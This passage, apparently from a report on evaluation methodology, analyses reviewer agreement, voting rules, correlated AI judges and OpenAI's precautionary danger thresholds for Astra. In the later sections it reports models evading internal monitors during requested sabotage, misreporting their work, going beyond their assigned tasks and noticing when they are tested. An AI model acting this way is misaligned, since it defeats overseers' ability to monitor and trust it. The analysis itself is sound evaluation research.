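1. Each reviewer reads the packet alone and records a verdict with reasons.
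2. Someone compares the verdicts and calculates how often they agree.
3. The reviewers discuss the packets on which they differ. They may change their verdicts, but the first ones stay on record.
4. An adjudicator who hasn't yet judged the packet settles what remains, or sends it to the owner of the requirement.

The team has to measure agreement before the reviewers discuss the packet. Two reviewers who read it separately and both fail it have reached the same finding independently. If one of them fails it only after hearing the other's argument, the second fail may show only that the argument was good, or that a senior colleague made it.

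The clinician who checked VERDICT, the clinical-trial system described earlier, initially agreed with its AI judges on 17 of 32 pairs. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician changed four more verdicts to match theirs, which raised raw agreement from 53% to 66%. Those changes may have corrected mistakes, but the 66% doesn't measure independent agreement.

A consensus can also hide one reviewer's influence. If Ruth and Tom always adopt Irene's verdict, the record shows complete agreement, but the panel makes as many mistakes as Irene would alone. Comparing the first verdicts with the final ones can reveal this. Suppose each reviewer started out alone against the other two on ten packets. If the group moved to Irene's side on eight of her ten, but to Ruth's and Tom's sides on only one each, Irene is deciding most of the disputed packets. She may simply be the best reviewer. To find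 out, the company could ask an outsider to judge some of those packets without knowing who took which side.

Some teams don't publish enough for readers to check how often reviewers agreed. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tests AI agents on healthcare administration, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. At least one practising healthcare worker, another clinician and five of the paper's authors reviewed each candidate task. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and a board-certified arbiter decided any clinical dispute that remained. The paper gives no agreement statistic because the log recorded only accept or reject decisions, but those are enough to calculate agreement on whole tasks if the log shows who made each one. Five authors can outvote two clinicians, so it would help readers to know how often that happened.

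### How each rule changes the errors

Suppose three reviewers judge independently. Each wrongly passes a bad case 20% of the time and wrongly withholds a pass from a good case 20% of the time. (These are round numbers, since estimating real error rates takes cases with known answers.)

Suppose three reviewers each judge a case wrongly 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. Under majority rule, a bad case passes if at least two of them are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. Requiring a unanimous pass lowers this to 0.2³ = 0.8%, because all three must be wrong. But a good case then passes only if all three are right, so the panel withholds the pass 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time.

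| Rule | Bad case wrongly passed | Good case wrongly denied a pass | Reviews per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 3 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they split | 10.4% | 10.4% | 2.32 on average |
| Unanimity to pass | 0.8% | 48.8% | Up to 3 |

A tiebreak has the same error rates as a majority of three, because a third verdict only matters when the first two differ. The first two differ in 32% of cases, so the company saves most of the third reviewer's time. The two rules are not equivalent if the tiebreaker knows who gave which verdict and tends to side with one of the reviewers.

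Using the earlier values, a wrong pass carries a loss of 20 and a wrong fail a loss of 4. If the company treats every denied pass as a fail, unanimity has a lower expected loss than majority rule only when more than about 44% of the cases are bad. If it treats a denied pass as a hold with a loss of 1, the threshold drops to about 17%. Unanimity produces many unnecessary refusals, so it suits a company that can investigate them with little effort.

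### One pass, one hold and one fail

With three verdicts, a rule must state what it takes to pass, what it takes to fail, and what happens otherwise. The next table uses the same 20% error rates but splits the verdicts other than pass into hold and fail. On a good case, each reviewer passes 80% of the time, holds 15% and fails 5%. On a bad case, the figures are 20%, 15% and 65%.

| Rule | Result of one pass, one hold and one fail | Good case: pass / hold / fail | Bad case: pass / hold / fail |
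|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, otherwise hold | Hold | 89.6% / 9.7% / 0.7% | 10.4% / 17.8% / 71.8% |
| Majority, with a fourth reviewer if all three differ | The fourth reviewer's verdict | 92.5% / 6.6% / 0.9% | 12.7% / 7.8% / 79.4% |
| Unanimity to pass, majority to fail, otherwise hold | Hold | 51.2% / 48.1% / 0.7% | 0.8% / 27.4% / 71.8% |
| Most severe verdict | Fail | 51.2% / 34.5% / 14.3% | 0.8% / 3.5% / 95.7% |

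Taking the most severe verdict catches nearly every bad case. It also fails 14.3% of good cases, even though each reviewer fails only 5% of them, because one careless fail is enough to fail the case. Requiring two fails turns almost all of those mistakes into holds. That is a good tradeoff before release, but a worse one for a live model, because 27.4% of bad cases then stay in use while somebody investigates.

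The most severe verdict is a better choice when the reviewers have different expertise. If only one of three reviewers understands biology and she fails the model on a biological point, two passes from her colleagues are hardly evidence that she is wrong.

When the verdicts are one pass, one hold and one fail, a hold is a sensible default, but the reviewers' reasons should determine the next step. If Irene's fail is based on a log line that the others missed, they can check it and change their verdicts in a few minutes. If it is based on her reading of "unauthorised", a vote is the wrong way to settle it, because reviewers can reasonably vote on what happened in a run but not on what the requirement means. If the missing logs are found and show no problems, and Tom switches to a pass, majority rule would release the agent and in effect adopt Ruth's definition. Another panel with two people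 like Irene would fail the same agent.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that in some share of cases, something such as a misleading summary of the logs leads all three to the same verdict. That verdict is still wrong 20% of the time, and the reviewers judge the other cases independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors then equals that share.

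| Correlation between errors | Majority passes a bad case | Unanimous panel passes a bad case | Unanimous panel denies a good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.2 | 12.3% | 4.6% | 43.0% |
| 0.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 37.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between reviewers weakens the unanimity rule the most. At a correlation of 0.4, the rule passes more than ten times as many bad cases as it would with independent reviewers, and it still denies a pass to more than a third of the good ones.

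Correlations of this size are realistic for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine models. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. About half of these shared mistakes came from overusing one label, which was correct for only 16.5% of items. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at the same average correlation, a hundred of them would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges.

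*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the judges' shared errors. Model family did make a difference on one dataset, but the ten judges still provided only as much evidence as 3.36 independent ones.

Neither result gives a correlation for human reviewers, who can at least ask for evidence missing from the packet. A company can avoid some shared errors by giving its reviewers the raw logs instead of a single summary. It can also combine different kinds of checks, such as a program that reads the server's records and a person who reads the transcript.

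### Three votes from one judge

χ-Bench uses both kinds of check. A run passes only if a program finds that the simulator's records meet fixed conditions and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, also passes it. The judge votes three times on each scoring question and the majority decides, with ties counted as fails. (With three yes-or-no votes, a tie can arise only if a vote is missing.)

The three votes agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.868, and the majority differed from at least one vote 6.64% of the time. Chen and colleagues rightly call this a check of the judge's stability, which can't reveal a consistent bias.

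GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, then judged three of the agents again. The leading agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, dropped from 28.0% to 21.8%. An agent running on GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9. A judge that favours its own model family could produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the margins of error on the original scores are about eight points. A healthcare worker also checked nine of the leading agent's runs and passed six, while Claude passed seven. Nine runs are too few to show which judge is more accurate.

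The program offers only partial protection because it stops the judge from passing a run alone but not from failing one alone, which the judge often does. The two gave the same verdict on 65.6% of runs, and the judge also failed 90.3% of the runs that the program failed, so in at least seven out of ten disagreements the program passed the run and the judge failed it.

### A tiebreak between two model families

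In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the notes that AI scribes draft from doctors' consultations. An AI model found 5,898 candidate errors important enough to check. Two AI reviewers from different model families, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then examined each candidate and were told to refute it if they had any defensible reason to. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

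The two reviewers agreed on 86.2% of candidates before any tiebreak, but kappa was only 0.44 because both refuted most candidates. They both kept 423 candidates and split on 812, so their agreement on "genuine error" was 0.51. The tiebreaker upheld 195 of the split candidates and rejected 617, so nearly a third of the 618 errors in the final count depend on its verdict.

As tiebreaker, GPT-5.4 sided with Claude 531 times and with GPT-5.5 281 times, although it has the same developer as GPT-5.5. These counts are weak evidence against favouritism because Claude was the stricter reviewer, and any strict tiebreaker would usually have sided with it. The published totals imply that GPT-5.4 upheld about 25% of the candidates that only GPT-5.5 had kept and about 17% of those that only Claude had kept. That gap could come from favouritism or from differences between the candidates.

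Fox and colleagues had stored each reviewer's first verdicts, so they could compare the panel with its members on a sample of 1,295 candidates. They also gave the Claude reviewer a more lenient instruction, which asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates counted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
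| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreaker to Claude moved the count by one percentage point, while changing the instruction moved it by about 70. A company that spends more time choosing between majority and unanimity than writing the requirement has its priorities backwards.

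Two clinicians who didn't know the panel's verdicts also judged 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated important but refuted. They judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests the strict instruction discards real errors, but the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these checks, so they may accept almost anything flagged. The panel also treats a failed or unreadable reply as a refutation, so a fault in the reviewing makes the scribes look better.

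### Whether escalation finds the truth

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of real scientific papers and tested whether AI reviewers caught them. Three AI judges from different families decided whether each review had caught each error. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions.

When the judges split in an uncertain way or had low confidence, which happened 34.9% of the time, a single judge decided again with the full paper. This judge confirmed the first majority in 92.3% of these cases, and its reversals changed 2.7% of all verdicts.

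The 92.3% confirmation rate is weak evidence that the first majority was right. The second-stage judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had already voted on the first panel. At least four-fifths of the escalated decisions had been unanimous, so reversing any of those meant reversing its own vote. It did have new evidence from the full paper, and it sometimes reversed the decision, but the confirmation rate can't show whether those reversals were improvements.

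A small human check gives better evidence. One of the paper's authors judged 132 decisions about a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with catching an error and the author had not. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The panel may therefore be slightly lenient, and a vote among its three judges would not reveal leniency they all share.

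The judges also agreed largely because of the question they were asked. They had a list of the planted errors and only had to look for them in the review. A similar panel, working with unaltered papers and no answer key, had to decide whether a reviewer's complaint described a real problem. The correlation between pairs of judges was 0.90 to 0.93 on the first task and 0.32 to 0.58 on the second. Reviewers of an AI agent will do better with "Did the agent delete a file outside the folder?" than with "Did the agent behave responsibly?", provided that the narrower question matches the requirement.

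Escalation is more likely to correct errors if the adjudicator is new to the packet, receives evidence the panel lacked and doesn't know the vote. Some unanimous verdicts should go to the adjudicator too, because an error that every reviewer shares never produces a split. Zubeldia and colleagues sent many unanimous verdicts forward, which is a strength of their design.

They also tested what happens when one of the three judges drops out and the other two can tie. Their own reviewing system's score on the astrophysics papers fell from 70.6% to as low as 63.3% when a tie counted as a miss, but stayed within 1.7 points of the original when a tie counted as a catch. Any panel that might lose a member needs a rule for ties before it starts.

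### Practice cases and better criteria

Reviewers can find many of their differences in a calibration session before the real reviews begin. Each reviewer judges the same ten or twenty practice packets alone, and then the group discusses the ones they disagreed on. The set should include borderline packets, since reviewers can agree on easy ones without learning where the boundaries between pass, hold and fail are. Afterwards, the team should measure agreement on new packets, because agreement on the old ones would partly reflect what people remember from the discussion.

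Calibration can also teach all the reviewers the same mistake. To check for this, the organiser can plant a known fault in a few practice packets, such as a deletion that the instructions plainly forbade. If the whole group passes such a packet, the session has made the reviewers consistent without making them accurate.

Fixing a scoring guide in advance helps, but reviewers can still disagree. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), three experts used such a guide to score social-science research produced with AI, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.67. The separate kappas for each pair would show whether one expert causes most of the disagreement. If so, the organiser should start by talking to that person.

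When a dispute exposes a gap in the requirement, the team should fill the gap instead of settling only the packet at hand. In the scribe study, for example, an AI auditor reread 40 cases in which the panel had refused to count a missing fact as an error. In ten of them, the panel's reason was that the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A sentence in the requirement stating whether a mention elsewhere is enough would settle all ten, and any later cases like them, without case-by-case adjudication.

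The team might revise the file-server agent's requirement to "The model must not delete a backup unless the user's instruction names it." They would then give the new wording a version number, apply it to the disputed packet and rejudge any earlier packet whose verdict depended on the same word. If the revision changes an earlier verdict, the record should keep both verdicts and the version of the requirement used for each.

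Someone can also use a revision halfway through an evaluation to get a favoured model passed. In the system that Zhu and colleagues tested, people had to approve the research question and the method before later results were visible. Similarly, the owner of the requirement can rule on a short description of the dispute that leaves out the model's name, its score and the names of the reviewers on each side.

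Some disputes will remain because both positions are reasonable, and the criterion can record that. In the lung-cancer study by Wang and colleagues, senior doctors wrote the standards before seeing any of the treatment plans. Of their 240 rules, 139 described something acceptable and 101 described something acceptable only under stated conditions. The rules also allowed for reasonable disagreement and unresolved questions. A panel that has to agree on one answer for every case would lose that information, and the next panel would repeat the argument.

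## How AI developers decide when a danger cannot be ruled out

The company with the file-server agent can keep it on hold while somebody looks for the missing logs. A developer that suspects its new model could help people make biological weapons has a harder problem, because its staff may already be using the model and someone has to decide how tightly to guard it while the tests continue.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat through connected equipment without human help. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models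 need them during development too.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results. It considers two questions about each model, and its options roughly match pass, hold and fail.

| Question | Pass | Hold | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model below the danger threshold? | Threshold not crossed | "Deep dive" to gather more evidence | Threshold crossed |
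| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Recommend release | Request further evaluation | Recommend better safeguards or a different kind of release |

A developer can still release a model that fails on the danger threshold if the model's safeguards pass. This is how OpenAI could declare a model Critical and release it in the same week.

### Treating doubt as danger

OpenAI has also used a verdict that isn't in the table, treating a model as above a danger threshold without finding that it is. Under this precautionary rule, a developer that can't show a model is below the threshold applies the safeguards meant for models above it.

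The rule treats a hold as a fail only for choosing safeguards. It leaves open whether the model is dangerous, so reporting a precautionary "High" as a finding of High capability overstates the evidence. Precaution makes sense when a wrong pass would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards.

Under a precautionary approach, hold and fail trigger the same safeguards, so a disagreement between two reviewers matters in practice only if one of them chooses pass. Of the 33 disagreements between reviewers A and B, 13 were between hold and fail and would have made no difference to the safeguards.

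Developers can't apply the rule literally, because no test can completely rule out a capability. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more. If the rule were applied literally, every model would be rated Critical in every category. OpenAI instead relies on judgement and on *indicative thresholds*, which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a danger threshold.

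### Biology, from ChatGPT agent to Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging possibly unsafe requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's precautionary decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI later gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

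More than a year later, OpenAI was still relying on precaution for its strongest model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests used to judge whether a model has High capability in biology. Astra refused to answer some questions, so the scores depend on how refusals are counted.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes |
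|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended questions on published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted refusals as successes and concluded that Astra was above three of the four thresholds. If it had counted refusals as failures, Astra would have been above only two. As with the cheating attempts in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the more cautious way of counting gives the higher score. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests Astra passed had become too easy to be informative, and was considering retiring them.

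It decided that Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High, and added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might eventually change this conclusion. These studies have no published deadline. Once the safeguards are on, a developer has little reason to hurry, even though some users' legitimate questions are blocked. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 82.9% of the requests they should have blocked, compared with 66.2%.

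By February 2026, Anthropic's models already passed most of its quick biology tests. These results can't support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, but they also don't establish that it can help somebody build a weapon.

### Astra's 25 days between doubt and "Critical"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

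On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, citing preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical.

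OpenAI attributed the change to "more evidence" and additional evaluations. It had published no scores on 7 August, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence released in September was new. That evidence included:

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI warned that memory may have inflated this score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another published one and used that.
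- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them in training. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also used two flaws that nobody had previously known about.
- **Expert-led tests.** Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.
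- **Outside tests.** Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A careful reviewer could have kept Astra on hold. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and asking the model to adapt its attack might count as human intervention. OpenAI explained its verdict with the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step". Irregular's result also conflicts with OpenAI's own tests, unless the two used "hardened" in different senses. Disagreement over the verdict would have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already begun applying stricter safeguards while it was unsure.

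Precaution still left open how much work to stop. The April 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. (It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rule may have changed by then.)

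OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient for release, and the evidence was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors, which were one of the safeguards. OpenAI published these results and released the model on 3 September. Six days later it expanded its discussion of the tests' limits, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

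### Where OpenAI didn't use the rule

OpenAI judged Astra to be below the Critical threshold in biology and below the High threshold in AI self-improvement. It did not take the precaution of treating Astra as above either threshold.

For biology, OpenAI used one test kept from earlier models and three new ones, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary, and for the three new tests it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. One test asks a model to predict how mutations affect a human protein. The threshold was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI did not report how much the experts' answers varied. If most suggested about 0.60, the verdict looks fairly safe, but if several suggested 0.40, those experts would have considered the threshold met.

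The published figures for AI self-improvement are even harder to interpret. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%). OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold but didn't give the threshold with the result. If the threshold was 80%, one more fixed bug would have put Astra over it.

The framework lets the advisory group conclude that a model is below a danger threshold if it misses the indicative thresholds. But missing a threshold on a lower-bound test doesn't prove that the capability is absent. The precautionary rule therefore depends heavily on where the indicative thresholds are set, and a small change in them can determine whether an uncertain result is treated as dangerous.

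### Asking the staff

A developer can also survey its own researchers about how much a model helps them. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement seems suited to this, because a model meets it by being as useful as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher.

Suppose a company asks 21 researchers whether its model meets that description, and 15 answer no and six answer yes. Because the yes answers are worrying, a manager talks to those six people and finds that two misread the question, which leaves four yeses. But if a third of the people who answered no also misread it, talking to everyone would have added five yeses, for a total of nine. Following up only the worrying answers can therefore make a model look safer, even if every correction is accurate.

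Unanimous answers wouldn't be conclusive either. If 20 randomly chosen researchers all answered no, up to 14% of the staff could still think the answer is yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The threshold also concerns the model's overall effect on research, and a few people whose work has become several times faster could contribute more to that effect than a large majority who noticed little change.

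A useful report of such a survey would give the exact question, how the company chose the respondents, how much each respondent had used the model, and their answers before and after any follow-up. The company should also collect the answers privately. Researchers who work in the same office and own stock in the company are not independent judges of whether its next model needs expensive restrictions.

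### A release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 29 September 2026). In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

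OpenAI had evidence of bad conduct, so it didn't need the precautionary rule. The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions, for example, that it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Jain also said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report didn't name the evaluations. Without the scores or the standard, readers can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed limit or OpenAI refuses to release a model that is worse than the last one.

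The news reports call the release "shelved", "scrapped" or "cancelled", and none gives a condition under which OpenAI would bring the model back. A hold needs a stated next step, so on the public evidence the decision was a fail.

### Who recommended and who decided

| Case | Verdict | Who recommended it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent in biology, July 2025 | Treated as High as a precaution | Safety Advisory Group, according to the framework | Leadership, according to the framework |
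| Astra in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | Critical not ruled out | Not named | Not named |
| Astra in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | Critical | Not named | Not named |
| Astra's safeguards, September 2026 | Sufficient for release | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release shelved | Not named, though researchers flagged the behaviour | Not named |

OpenAI announced these verdicts without reporting a vote, a dissenting opinion or a measure of agreement. Its framework doesn't require any of them. It does require OpenAI to publish its reasons for major releases. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

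The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation could also follow from either unanimity or a split among the members. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or somebody the chief executive chooses, appoints the chair and the members, can reject their advice and can decide without them. The board can reverse leadership's decision.

### What happens to outsiders' findings

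Much safety testing still takes place inside AI companies, as Business Standard noted in November 2026. Outside evaluators can disagree in public, but developers don't have to act on the evaluators' findings.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published the same month, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The company had no specific and proportionate response on public record for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings in policy documents or actions, but only one case involved binding action.

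Companies may have acted on some of the findings in that 86%. A developer might fix a problem without crediting the evaluator, or keep quiet about a security measure so that attackers don't learn of it. Coders could also disagree about whether a response was "proportionate". But when nobody can connect a fix to a finding, the public can't check that the developer dealt with that finding.

Evaluators also have reasons to be tactful. NPR reports that no standard governs what their reports must include, and that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it has access to their unreleased models. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also promotes business use of Anthropic's products. The absence of criticism in an outside report is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator had no criticism.

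### Whether to publish dissent

Part of the argument for publishing a company's internal dissent is that leadership has the power to overrule its advisers. If it overruled most of them, the public would probably never know unless somebody disclosed it.

Knowing about any dissent would also make "cannot rule out" easier to interpret. In an advisory group of seven, all the members might be unsure whether a model is Critical. Or three might be sure that it is and four sure that it isn't, and they might settle on "cannot rule out" because everyone can accept it. The safeguards would be the same, but the first group needs more tests, while the second may need to agree on what "hardened" means.

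Critics of publication can reply that advisers speak more freely in private. An adviser who expects to see their doubts in a newspaper may keep quiet, or may object to everything to avoid blame later. Removing names offers limited protection in a small group. For example, if the only virologist dissents on a point about viruses, colleagues will know who it was.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold some details than to withhold all dissent. OpenAI didn't name the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into because they might still be vulnerable, and it kept parts of its safeguards report private so that attackers couldn't use them. But an attacker would learn nothing about either product from a vote count of five to two.

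The worry about candour is harder to dismiss. As a reasonable compromise, the group's members could record their verdicts separately before they discuss the model, and the company could publish the vote count and a short summary of the reasons a few months later. The board could see everything immediately. If leadership overrules the group, the company should disclose that at once, since it can do so without revealing how any individual voted.

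Some employees already publish their doubts on their own. NPR quotes an open statement in which OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. The public learns from such a statement about a general weakness in the tests, but not whether anyone who advised on a particular release shared the concern.

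## Whether agreement shows that verdicts are correct

Without an answer key, people often take reviewers' agreement as a sign that the reviewers are right. Most readers would have found the verdict on Astra more convincing, for example, if OpenAI had announced that its advisers voted seven to nothing to call it Critical. This can be a good inference. Gwet's two imaginary reviewers each judge 90% of transcripts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81% of transcripts and both wrong on 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

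That calculation relies on three premises:

1. Neither reviewer influenced the other's verdict.
2. Both applied the same requirement, and it was the right one.
3. Nothing led them both to make the same mistake.

(The reviewers also have to do better than guessing, and agreement means less for rare verdicts. If only 1% of transcripts are bad, a transcript that both reviewers fail still has a 55% chance of being good.)

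### How the premises fail

Two reviewers who both see an AI judge's verdict before giving their own are not independent, even if they never speak to each other, because the verdict can influence them both. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective article on AI judges in medicine, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. They recommend hiding the judge's score and confidence from clinicians during their first ratings.

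Reviewers can also agree on a verdict while applying different requirements. The article describes research by DeLucia and colleagues in which AI judges and clinicians sometimes both found a medical answer incomplete but rarely named the same omission. Every agreement coefficient counts such a case as a match. If the developer added what the judge found missing, the clinicians would still fail the answer.

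Reviewers can also agree because they all apply the same wrong requirement. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example from Anthropic's November 2026 advice on safety evaluations. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals, even though it never directs anyone to help. Graders would agree almost perfectly on this test because refusals are easy to recognise.

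Low agreement can be a sign of a faulty requirement rather than careless reviewers. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations by Misrai and colleagues, in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgment was used as the reference. If, for example, one urologist accepted 15 of 20 flags, another 10 and the third 5, the auditor's measured accuracy would be 75%, 50% or 25%.

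A team can test for carelessness by giving reviewers some of the same packets again a few weeks later. Careless reviewers will often contradict their earlier verdicts. Reviewers who define a word differently will mostly repeat their own verdicts and keep disagreeing with each other. If that happens, the owner of the requirement should define the word.

Some requirements leave room for judgment even when their wording is clear. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate the question of whether a note kept an emergency instruction, where disagreement means that somebody is wrong, from the question of whether a note is complete enough, where clinicians can differ for good reasons. On the second kind of question, evaluators can claim only that an AI judge's verdict falls within the range of clinicians' views.

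Shared mistakes are harder to detect. The panel of nine AI judges described earlier provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges would. Shared mistakes can also go mostly in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges rated 50 answers on whether a medical AI had responded appropriately when it lacked information. All four accepted more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Compared with the human reference, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, while Grok, the most balanced, was too lenient 10 times and too strict 4 times.

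A majority vote can't cancel out mistakes that mostly go the same way. But the stricter clinician isn't necessarily right. The two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so some of the judges' apparent leniency may be the stricter clinician's severity, and the judges' agreement with one another can't show whether it is.

### What a comparison with experts can miss

Checking an AI judge against human experts is better than checking it against other AI judges. Ryan reports that Anthropic listed checking against human experts among three steps developers should prioritise, along with reporting uncertainty and defining what to measure before testing. The value of such a check depends on how agreement is measured.

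Gershon and colleagues, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, evaluated a pediatric decision-support system. AI judges agreed with physicians on an ordinal safety scale (one with ordered levels). When given a pass/fail prompt, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Both results can be true because ranking answers is a different task from deciding which ones pass. If physicians rate five answers from 1 to 5 and consider the lowest two unsafe, a judge could match all five ratings and still pass every answer. Despite perfect agreement on the scale, its rate of wrong passes would be 100%, because it passed both unsafe answers.

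Abou Mrad and colleagues don't report how many answers were unsafe, and 100% of four answers is much weaker evidence than 100% of 200. A poster by Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and Yitzhaki about a pediatric chatbot, apparently from the same project, covers only 51 queries.

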